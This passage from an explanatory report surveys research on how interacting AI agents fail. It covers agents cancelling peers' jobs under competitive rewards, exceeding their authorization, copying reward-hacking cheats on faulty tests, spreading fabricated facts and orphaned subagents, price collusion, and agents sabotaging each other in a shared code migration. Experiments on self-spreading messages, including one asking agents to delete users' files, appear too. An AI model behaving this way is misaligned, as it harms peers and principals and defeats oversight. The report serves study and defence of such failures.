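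Kanchi varied whether the reward was independent or competitive, whether the prompt listed an action on the peer's pipeline among the agent's options, and whether the prompt stated what that action would lead to. Kanchi ran 52 episodes of each of the eight combinations with each of three models, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The agents' tools and permissions stayed the same throughout, so an agent could always cancel its peer's job, whether or not the prompt mentioned it.

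Number of episodes out of 52 in which an agent acted on its peer's release, from Kanchi's experiment:

| Reward | Peer's job listed | Payoff stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | No | No or yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | No | No or yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Competitive | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
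| Competitive | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

No agent acted on its peer's release when the prompt didn't list that option, even under competition. When the prompt listed it and the reward was competitive, some did, though the effect of competition was statistically clear only for Sonnet 4.5. When the prompt also stated the payoff, the numbers rose to 18, 52 and 48 out of 52 for the three models, a clear increase for each. A few agents interfered even without competition when the prompt listed the option and stated its payoff.

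The agents' written reasoning usually fits the incentive. In 347 of 396 crossings (88%), it mentioned the reward formula or the agent's standing relative to its peer, and in about half it worked through the arithmetic. Kanchi does not claim to know why the listing matters so much. It may draw the agent's attention to a move it would not otherwise consider, or the agent may treat a listed option as approved.

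An agent can interfere even when the prompt does not list the action, as one GLM-5 agent out of ten did in a smaller, earlier test with the incident queue. In two of the build-system combinations where the action was unlisted, GLM-5 returned no text in about a third of its calls, so some of its zeros for interference may come from a failure to respond. Listing still poses a practical danger. A programmer might have the software list every job in the project for convenience, and a manager might set the agents a target based on who does better. An insider could also add the option on purpose, and the logs would then show only that the agent chose it.

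The experiment leaves some doubt about how freely the agents chose. A perfect player who starts behind can still ship on time, but the agent that started behind never did in 1,247 episodes. Kanchi therefore does not claim that these agents gave up a legitimate route they could have managed. The setting is also simulated, and each pair is two copies of one model. Real teams often mix models and work from less clearly written assignments, and either difference could change the numbers in ways that are hard to predict.

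Competition also affects how agents treat each other in conversation. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) reports that language models made inflated claims and became inflammatory and aggressive when the prompt made their debate an explicit contest. They showed little of this behaviour without that prompt, and their general ability did not predict how competitive they became. The study covered only debates, so it does not show that competition would lead an agent to cancel someone else's work.

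### Will better models outgrow the problem?

Kanchi's results with two newer models give some reason for optimism. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did not interfere in any of their 100 episodes. When the incident-queue test listed the harmful option and stated its effect, Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each interfered in 9 of 10 episodes, and the two newer models in none. In one episode, Sonnet 5.5 described sabotaging the other incident as a tempting shortcut, then rejected it because it would harm the other participant. Restraint like this would prevent some of the worst coordination failures.

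However, the zeros come from small groups, mostly of 10 episodes, and a model that interferes a quarter of the time could still produce none in 10. Twenty of the 100 episodes also left out the listing, and hardly any model interfered without it. Kanchi treats the Sonnet result as the cleaner of the two because Opus 5.5 may have recognised that it was in a test.

About 88% of the newer models' refusals mentioned harm or fairness, and only about 28% mentioned whose resource it was. An agent that holds back because it expects to hurt someone may still act outside its task when it sees no harm. In shared systems, agents often can't see the harm. For example, a coding agent may rename a function without knowing that another agent is about to call it.

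AuthorizationBench provides the strongest evidence against relying on better models to prevent oversteps, because its models are recent and its tasks are ordinary. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.3 each completed about 95% of the tasks, yet GLM 5.3 had the worst rates of oversteps. Across all the combinations of model, effort and harness, Zhang and colleagues found no relation between completing tasks and staying within them. Similarly, in Shen's experiments, the training that made the small model more productive also made it break more limits. Training models specifically to respect limits may well work, since Shen's penalty reduced violations without reducing useful work.

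A good result on one test may not carry over to another. Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of unnecessary privilege in the study by Yang, Bu and colleagues, yet it overstepped in 27.7% of coding tasks when Qu and colleagues ran it in Claude Code, the highest rate in their benchmark. The same model overstepped in 1.1% of tasks in OpenHands, a harness that asks before it continues.

This suggests that the harness can matter more than the model. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a larger test of this idea by the same research group, reports oversteps in 19.51% of 10,000 coding runs. This is not an estimate of the ordinary rate, because the method deliberately favours scenarios likely to cause trouble. The harness accounted for 56% of the variation in overstep rates between combinations of model and harness, the model for 21%, and interactions between the two for the rest. The harness that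 did best in the first benchmark did not always do well in this one. OpenHands with the model GLM-5 had the highest rate, overstepping in 57.2% of runs.

Zhang and colleagues found much less difference between harnesses. The harness averages ranged from 18.1% to 19.7%, while the averages for the four models ranged from 15.4% to 23.7%. Every harness had the same business tools and task context, which may have removed some of the differences that Qu and colleagues measured between coding products. It is unclear which result better applies to a particular workplace. In both studies, choosing the best model would not have been enough to fix the problem.

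The risk also grows with the number of agents. Even at the lowest overstepping rate in AuthorizationBench, 10.5%, the chance that at least one of ten agents oversteps while each completes a single task is 1 − 0.895¹⁰, or about 67%. With a model that overstepped in only 1% of tasks, the chance would be about 10%, which is still high for a team that runs such jobs every day. This calculation assumes that agents overstep independently. Agents that copy a peer's rule-breaking would overstep in clusters, so many agents in a group that had seemed reliable could overstep at the same time.

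## How one agent's overstep passes to the others

When one agent oversteps, another agent often receives the resulting file, message or request before any person sees it, and builds its own work on it. The second agent could stop the damage there, but it usually doesn't, because it has little information to distinguish an overstep from ordinary work.

### What the receiving agent has to go on

Suppose agent A is assigned to update the prices of one product line, and agent B prepares invoices from the same price list. A notices that a second product line looks out of date, changes those prices too, and tells B the list is ready. B receives only that message and a list in the usual format. To catch the extra change, it would also need A's assignment, the old prices and a record of who approved the new ones.

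Reid and colleagues describe several conditions that leave agents in B's position. One is the free-text handoff, which left the booking agent guessing about the flight to Sydney. Another is that developers train language models mostly for conversations with a single user, whose authority the model doesn't normally question. A message from another agent is just more text in the model's context, and the model tends to treat it as if somebody had approved it. In many systems, each agent also checks only its own part of the job, and no agent compares the final result with what the principal asked for.

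A form with compulsory fields would show B when a value was missing, but not when one was wrong. *Maat* (2026), which proposes fixed checks between agents, gives the example of an insurance payout that comes with a formal explanation but still breaks the contract.

B's own judgement may not help much either. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If A and B run on the same model, B is likely to find A's mistake plausible.

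### How a wrong output travels

Suppose five agents work in a line and each does its step correctly 95% of the time. If their mistakes were independent and any one of them spoiled the result, the line would succeed in about 77% of runs (0.95⁵). *Maat* offers this kind of calculation only as a rough guide, because later agents reuse earlier agents' output, so an early mistake can grow. For example, an invented discount can lead to a wrong invoice. The calculation can also be too pessimistic, since a later agent sometimes corrects an earlier one. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers both possibilities and a third, in which the receiving agent replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

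Cemri and colleagues made an early count of where multi-agent systems fail. Reid and colleagues report that roughly a third of the failures in that count arose between agents. Agents withheld information, didn't ask for clarification, wandered off the task, or acted against their own stated reasoning. Cemri and colleagues attribute this to agents failing to model what their peers know, need or are about to do. Their study dates from 2025, and the models and the software around them have changed so much since that the proportion is now mainly of historical interest.

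*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs back to the point where something first went wrong. The first visible symptom appeared a median of five recorded steps later. In the most common pattern, one agent formed a false belief about the task and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. About 90% of the failed runs of one system, Magentic-One, contained evidence against the error that the agents never used. Because the study covered only failed runs, it can't show how often agents catch errors in runs that succeed.

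Reid and colleagues also describe a study by Barrak in which three agents worked in sequence as planner, executor and critic. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

Agents can follow a wrong message even when they have the right answer. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examines a single handoff in which the receiving agent has enough evidence to correct the sender. The receiver moved towards the sender's particular wrong answer rather than making random errors, and its step-by-step reasoning sometimes cited the correct evidence before adopting the sender's conclusion. Asking an agent to reason more carefully is therefore an uncertain remedy.

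Errors also become harder to spot as agents reword them. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) measures this effect along a line of agents and concludes that when a check happens matters more than which tool is used. In the pricing example, somebody who compares A's list with the old one can see the extra changes at once. The same mistake is much less obvious after B has turned the list into several hundred invoices, each with correct arithmetic.

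Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, studied 944 problems that developers reported in 21 open-source projects. The most common kind concerned how the software organises and runs the agents. In one case, a manager agent sent structured data to a program that expected plain text. A mismatch like that usually gets reported because it produces an error message. A wrong price in the right format produces no error message, so bug reports are probably a poor guide to how often wrong outputs pass between agents unnoticed.

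### A fabrication that became a file

Shared files can make an invented fact look like a real one. The AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest, gives agents from several companies their own computers, a group chat and long-running goals. In 2025, four of the agents were organising an event in San Francisco to celebrate a story they had written.

According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one named as an export of the 93-person list. Any agent that came across the file now had apparent proof that the list existed. All four agents spent four days trying to recover the contacts, even though several people repeatedly told them there had never been any. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and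 ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk.

The agents' memories kept the error going. Each agent writes notes that become part of its context in later sessions. An administrator's message in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* explains that one agent had probably hallucinated some lost sign-up responses and that all the agents had then recorded them in memory. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* points out that such summaries tend to keep a conclusion and drop the doubts that came with it. In another Village episode, agents spent a day looking for a document that didn't exist and then took a human correction as gaslighting. Their logs were evidence only that they had searched for the document.

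The agents in the mailing-list case came from three companies, but this mix of models did not prevent the error from spreading. Reid and colleagues suggest recording who created each shared file and on what evidence, which would have helped here because Sonnet's file was empty and had no source.

Newer models have made similar mistakes. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how several Claude agents in the Village promoted a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits. The charity Heifer International rejected it in separate replies to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus understood the reply it received, but Sonnet told the group that the charity had declined the tool and also "validated" it. The other agents repeated the validation claim in dozens of emails. Opus eventually wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally, although its memory contained the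 rejection next to Sonnet's claim.

Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' reasoning. The Village is not a controlled experiment, and people are more likely to retell its strangest episodes, so these cases show how a false claim can take hold but not how often it does.

### Requests the sender had no authority to make

Confused deputies, which carry out such requests, are much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what it calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

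Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics for the company in another file, so Tymshare gave it permission to write anywhere in that file's folder, which held the billing records too. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records.

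The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company added the new permission. Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources. The customer gave it authority to write debugging output, and the company gave it authority to write statistics. The compiler had no way to indicate which authority it was using, so the customer could get it to use the company's.

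The same thing can happen between AI agents. Suppose a support agent can only read customer records, while a database agent can delete them. The support agent decides that an old account is a duplicate and asks the database agent to remove it. The database agent sends the command, and the database deletes the account because that agent has permission to delete records. Unlike the compiler, the database agent could consider whether the request was proper. But if the support agent writes that the customer approved the deletion, the database agent has no other evidence of that approval.

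Asking a second agent may not help if both agents rely on the same evidence. Kozobarich describes an experiment in which two agents correctly rejected a suspicious request after checking with each other. They counted their agreement as extra confirmation, though both had relied on the same sign of the sender's identity, which an attacker might have controlled. The same method could easily have led them to accept a fraudulent request.

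Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a token that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. A customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing a name. Customers would have no capability for the billing file, so they could not pass one to the compiler. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend that permissions narrow each time one agent delegates to another, and that each agent check at the moment of acting that the principal has approved the request.

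Capabilities work well when the sender lacks a permission, but less well when its permissions are too broad. Agent A in Kanchi's build system would hold a capability to cancel B's jobs and could pass it to a third agent, which would find nothing wrong with the request. To prevent this, the platform would have to issue capabilities based on each agent's assignment instead of its role.

### Agents that outlive their supervisor

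Stopping the agent that overstepped may not stop the work it started. Reid and colleagues describe supervisors that are shut down while the subagents they started keep working on their assigned tasks with nobody watching them. Engineers often call these leftover subagents *orphans*.

Suppose a principal asks an orchestrator to remove unused code from one module, and it starts six subagents to clean up the whole project. The principal notices and stops the orchestrator. The subagents keep deleting code because their contexts don't include the stop instruction. Each subagent's record looks correct, since the subagent is doing what the orchestrator assigned.

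Software can solve most of this problem without relying on any agent's judgement. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown pass automatically from a supervisor to everything it started, that subagents expire after a set time, and that the platform cap how many can run at once. Expiry helps even if the shutdown signal works, since a subagent may lose its connection before the signal arrives. None of these measures undoes changes the subagents have already made.

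### Copying what a peer got away with

Agents can also learn an overstep from each other without passing on any work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how this happens. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The experiments included 20,111 agents, where each session in which an agent submitted work counts as one agent.

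Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. If the right answer to some input was 8 and the test expected 7, an agent could pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognised that input and returned 7. The agents were instructed not to do this, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified.

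When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each teammate's code from the previous round. The system labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty test. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison probably overstates the effect, because the cheats came from live teammates and may have appeared more often on problems where cheating was easy. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats each agent saw. The table shows the share of agents that cheated for three OpenAI models.

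| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single accepted cheat made a large difference to all three models. Agents may not need an example to cheat, given the 44% for gpt-5.6-luna. In another experiment, single agents were told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents with an empty record who were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated.

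Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection against copying. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves. Vaid suggests that agents may treat acceptance as permission, which would explain why they copied accepted cheats more often than rejected ones. Vaid also suggests that the record shows agents a working method, which would explain why many copied rejected cheats too.

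To see how far one cheat could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw six neighbours' previous code, with no labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for the others. But on the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The spread evidently depends heavily on the task, so the 30% would be a poor forecast for other kinds of work.

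Warnings helped most when they came early. When the cheat had no label, a warning from an honest agent in the team chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. After the system had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning. The same warning had almost no effect when it appeared as a note in the shared record.

Models also differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may not hold for every Anthropic model. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

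These agents worked on private copies of the code, so their cheating damaged nobody else's files. The experiments are evidence that rule-breaking can spread, but applying them to oversteps against a peer requires assuming that agents would copy those too. One incident gives some support for this assumption. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent taking part in an unauthorised attack on the company Hugging Face gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue.

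### How easily warnings stop the spread

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) reach a more reassuring conclusion about a related danger. They studied ideas that spread because each agent that adopts one tries to pass it on. To create texts that would spread, they used an automated search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the most successful messages. Some texts promoted a belief, such as the importance of whales or the dominance of AI systems over people, while others contained a request, such as to delete the files in a user's home directory.

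In one test, one of six coding agents tried to convert the others through private messages. In another, agents met in pairs and lost their context after each meeting, so an agent kept an idea only if it wrote the idea into a file. Agents that used the file the harness loads into the model's standing instructions passed the idea on in 55% of later meetings, compared with 17% for agents that saved it elsewhere.

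The best messages spread through many meetings, but adding a paragraph that warned agents about self-spreading ideas stopped the spread almost completely, even when the researchers searched again for messages that would get past it. Some warned agents also persuaded the agent trying to convert them to remove the idea from its own instructions. Harmful ideas generally spread less than benign ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely. The researchers also looked at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread such ideas but no evidence of great success. They describe the risk as real but currently limited.

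Both findings can be true because the agents faced different temptations. An idea that includes orders to rewrite the agent's instructions and recruit others looks suspicious and usually has nothing to do with the agent's job. A teammate's cheat includes no orders and helps the agent finish its task. The timing also differed. Papadopoulos and colleagues put the warning in the agents' instructions before the agents saw the idea, while many of Vaid's agents saw an accepted cheat as well as a warning. Ordinary oversteps between coworking agents seem closer to Vaid's case, so a paragraph of advice may not be enough to stop them.

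### Why more suspicion is not enough

Two experiments by Anthropic suggest why training agents to be more suspicious would not, by itself, solve the problems that trust causes.

In the first, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent wasn't warned that any scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a careful agent could work out which scout was lying. If the first scout reports that the north road is fast and two others report that it is blocked, that one disagreement might be an honest mistake. But if the first scout keeps contradicting the others, the agent should stop using its reports.

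As the scout lied more often, the agents chose worse routes. Claude Mythos 5 stayed close to 0.85 accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to about 0.62. Newer models generally did better, and the ranking was the same in four scenarios. These agents had several independent sources, but B rarely does when it receives one message from A, so real handoffs may be harder.

In the second experiment, a *hidden profile*, a group fails if it makes the opposite error. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also held facts that together showed the other was better. For example, everyone might have seen one candidate's excellent references, while only one agent knows that the candidate can't legally do the job. The group succeeds only if that agent speaks up and the others believe it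 over the apparent consensus.

Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups using the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, well below the 50% expected from tossing a coin. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups had enough information but wasted much of it in discussion.

The lone dissenter is lying in the scout test but right in the hidden-profile test. An agent that follows the majority will therefore do well on the first and badly on the second, while one that gives every dissenter the benefit of the doubt will do the reverse. So Anthropic's researchers argue that making agents generally more or less trusting would fix one error and worsen the other. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so better models may reduce both errors, but instructions to be more sceptical are less likely to.

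*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) shows how hard it is to write such instructions well. It studies false memories that spread through a group of agents, and one defence it proposes tells each agent to base its conclusions on its own knowledge and to demand strong reasons before changing its mind. This advice is sensible if the group is wrong, but in a hidden-profile task most agents' own knowledge points to the wrong answer, so the advice would make them harder to correct.

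Suspicion can also cause errors. Kozobarich describes a game in the AI Village in which agents built software together while secretly chosen saboteurs tried to slip a reference to an egg into the code. DeepSeek noticed irregular spacing in GPT-5's code and read it as a hidden message made of the letters E and G. The spacing contained no message, but the group voted GPT-5 out. On another day the agents voted out Claude Code after a technical failure, and stood by the decision even though a human administrator confirmed that the failure was real. One of them then recorded in its memory that Claude Code had falsely claimed platform problems.

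The game's rules made sabotage likely, so some suspicion was reasonable. But agents that distrust each other may also distrust the people trying to correct them. In shared work, they could reject correct results or redo a colleague's task, which might also be an overstep. Anthropic's researchers point out that human institutions handle this by making trust conditional. For example, a court discounts testimony from a witness with something to gain, yet still protects a lone witness against a crowd. Agents rarely have such an arrangement or a record of how reliable a peer has been.

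B can recognize many oversteps without judging A's character. If the platform lets B look up who was responsible for the second product line, B can see that A should not have changed that line's prices. Without that record, a suspicious B could only refuse the whole list, including the prices that A was right to change.

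## Why interacting agents are hard to predict

A record of who owns which price would let one agent notice when another oversteps, but it would not help when every agent keeps to its own task and their combined actions cause the damage. A clear example from 2011, long before language-model agents, involves only simple arithmetic.

### Two pricing programs

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes a colleague's attempt to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. By the next day, both sellers of the new copies were asking nearly $2.8 million.

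Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, kept reloading the page until he saw the pattern. Once a day, a seller named profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than every other seller. Eisen suspects that bordeebook had no copy and would have had to buy one to fill an order, so it charged well above the going price and relied on its better customer ratings.

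Suppose bordeebook's price starts at $100. Profnath's program sets $99.83, and bordeebook's program then sets 99.83 × 1.270589 = $126.84. Each round multiplies the price by

*g* = 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684,

a rise of about 27%. After *n* rounds the price is 100 × *g*<sup>n</sup>, which passes a million dollars once *g*<sup>n</sup> exceeds 10,000. That requires *n* to be more than ln 10,000 / ln 1.2684, or about 38.7. After 38 rounds the price is roughly $840,000, and after 39 it is $1,065,000. At one round a day, this takes less than six weeks.

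Each rule made sense only if the other seller set its price independently. A programmer who tested bordeebook's rule on a file of old competitor prices would have seen a steady 27% margin, because those prices couldn't react to the rule. On Amazon, each program calculated its price from the other's.

Prices rise without limit if *g* is above 1 and fall towards zero if it is below 1. With profnath's rule fixed, *g* is above 1 if bordeebook's mark-up is more than about 0.17%, and any smaller mark-up makes prices fall slowly. Neither seller could have worked out which would happen without knowing the other's multiplier.

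The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, evidently because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's program followed, to $134.97. Each program had stayed within its scope by changing only its own price, but had pushed the other outside the conditions it was designed for. Either seller could have stopped the spiral by setting an upper limit on its price, without knowing anything about the other.

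### Conversations with no end

In a *feedback loop*, an agent's output comes back to it as input through another agent. Language-model agents can form one in conversation. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran six agents for two weeks, each with its own email account and access to a chat server, while twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. One researcher told two of the agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The instructions were harmless, but every reply contained a new question, so neither agent ever finished its task. The two went on to design an unrequested protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a recurring job to check for new messages indefinitely.

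Accounts of how long the conversation lasted differ. The February 2026 text of *Agents of Chaos* gives at least nine days and about 60,000 tokens. The version on the researchers' website gives about an hour on 8 February, after which the agents shut down their relay jobs themselves. The hour is probably correct, because the website links it to the message logs. An hour is much less alarming than nine days, although the owner still paid for a conversation that somebody else had started.

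In another attempt, a researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to keep watching that file for changes. Ash started two programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources, but left both programs running.

Shapira and colleagues set these traps deliberately, and their setup did not follow the security advice for OpenClaw, the software the agents ran on. They say they wanted to show what could go wrong, not to estimate how often it does.

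### Many copies, one choice

A group can also fail because its members are too alike. Two copies of one model in the same situation tend to do the same thing, even if they have never communicated. Anthropic found several examples in its August 2026 experiments. In one, 30 agents on the same model started work at the same time on a shared computer game. Each could create a branch, a separate line of work inside the code repository, and give it any name, and 18 of them chose "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

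The habit that produced duplicate branch names did more harm when agents had to share a scarce resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

Asking more often is a reasonable way for a single agent to catch a free place. If every agent does it, none gains an advantage and the system has to handle many more requests. There is probably also a feedback loop, because a longer wait gives each agent more reason to keep asking.

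Similarity between agents makes a group's behavior hard to predict from tests of its members. If each of 30 agents has a 1% chance of making some costly mistake, the average number of mistakes is 0.3, whether or not the agents resemble each other. If they choose independently, 18 of them will practically never make the mistake together. If they all choose alike, there is a 1% chance that all 30 make it at once. Testing the agents one at a time will give 1% in both cases. The agents can all fail together even if nothing spreads between them, whereas in Vaid's teams cheating did spread.

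The agents' similarity hurt them in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. All the agents arrived at the same strategy, betrayed each other at the same time and reduced their total reward. In a pricing game, their similarity helped them at the expense of the simulated customers. Between three and eight agents sold goods with identical wholesale costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. The booksellers' programs also set prices by looking at a rival's, but their prices escalated instead of settling, so knowing that agents react to each other's prices is not enough to predict where the prices will go.

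Similar agents don't always behave alike. In the project where 45 agents looked for security flaws, all had the same prompt, yet they built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. Anthropic compared them with agents that worked alone on assigned sections of code. The lone agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, and the group found 266 using 27 million. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. About half the group's finds lay outside the assigned sections. Inside those sections, the group and the lone agents used a similar number of tokens per flaw, so the group's advantage came mostly from choosing where to look.

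The forum may have helped the group divide its work, and Anthropic suggests a forum as one possible remedy for flooded queues. But in another experiment, where agents had to make something impressive, more than half chose one of the same two projects even though they could talk to each other.

Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than this, since they will have different instructions and histories and won't all run on Claude. That seems right, but Reid and colleagues cite a study in which different models often gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that mixing models will remove only part of the similarity.

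### Misread intentions

Agents often have to guess why another agent did something, and they may have little evidence. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, an agent named Flux mistook its own chat messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code so the two could compare. Another agent, Ash, diagnosed the error correctly but did nothing about it. Flux realized its mistake after about six minutes.

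Another mistake involved an agent outside the lab. A researcher who did not own Ash told it a made-up password in confidence, then asked it to delete the email that mentioned the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup and did so once the researcher agreed, though the email survived on the provider's server. Ash then described what happened in a public post. Acquaintances of the lab reported that the outside agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. The outside agent could easily have missed from the post alone that the researcher whose secret it was had asked for the deletion.

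People make the same mistake about agents. An owner once saw two of the lab's agents replying to each other without pause, panicked, and took one down. A person turned out to have been prompting them every few messages.

### Clashing goals

Sometimes the agents' instructions really are incompatible. Anthropic built an experiment around a conflict of this kind that it had seen in real use. It told three copies of the same Claude model to move a program's backend, the part that runs on a server, from Python to a different language each, one to Rust, one to Go and one to TypeScript. Each agent had its own machine, but the backend was on a fourth machine they all shared, and at the start none of them knew about the others. The researchers let them work for four hours.

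Each agent soon found that its work on the shared machine did not last. Every model tested quickly concluded that the others were obstructing it on purpose. They began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own, and the sabotage became more aggressive as the episodes went on.

The people who wrote the instructions caused the clash of goals, because one backend could not end up in three languages. The agents became hostile because of how they interpreted each other, though none had set out to hurt anyone. Giving them each other's instructions might have removed the hostility, but only a principal could properly have resolved the clash.

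Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and sorted them by how they ended. In some, one agent locked the others out by force. In others, all but one agent gave up, or every agent accepted a truce. Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, with dozens unresolved after four hours for each model. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce.

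That final figure makes Mythos 5 look slightly better than it was, because in some episodes with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, an agent first won by force before the agents reversed this and made peace. Anthropic concludes that being better at carrying out tasks does not make a model more cooperative, but does let it take forceful action sooner. It considers the older models' main weakness to be that they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

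The principals may not want a truce, either. In many of the successful episodes the agents apologised, cleaned up and asked a person to step in, which is about the best that three agents with incompatible orders can do. In several Mythos 5 episodes they instead held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. In one, the Rust agent's reasoning shows it looking for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result, handed over the codebase and abandoned their instructions, so two of the three principals would have found that their agents had given up the job on terms the winner had skewed.

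### Mixed company

All three agents in the migration ran on the same model. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) studied what happens when agents on different models live together. The study ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents that could move about, trade, publish, propose laws and vote. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four. The agents' instructions prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the software allowed all three. Agents that ran out of energy died.

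The towns turned out very differently. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 town recorded no crimes, and all ten of its agents survived. Fortune (2026) reports that the Grok 4.1 Fast town recorded 183 crimes and died out within four days. The Gemini 3 Flash agents all survived but committed crimes throughout. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes, never voted, and all died. In the mixed town, three agents survived.

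Share of agents' actions that broke an explicit rule, from Akkil and colleagues:

| Model | In a town of its own kind | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |

The company behind the study emphasised that agents which followed the rules among agents of the same model broke them in a mixed town. The Claude agents did so, but the evidence is two thefts and one assault among 8,168 acts, all three by the same agent. By far the largest change was in the opposite direction, as Grok agents broke rules about a tenth as often in the mixed town as among themselves. Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 216 of the 237 violations there and the third committed 3, so an agent's model was a poor guide to its behaviour even within that town.

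Which town counts as orderly also depends on the measure. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lying. In 18 cases an agent begged its neighbours for credits and claimed to have none, although the town's ledger showed that it had some. In the mixed town, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 12 deceptions and traced none of them to a Claude agent. By that measure the Claude agents behaved better in the mixed town, though there were only two of them there.

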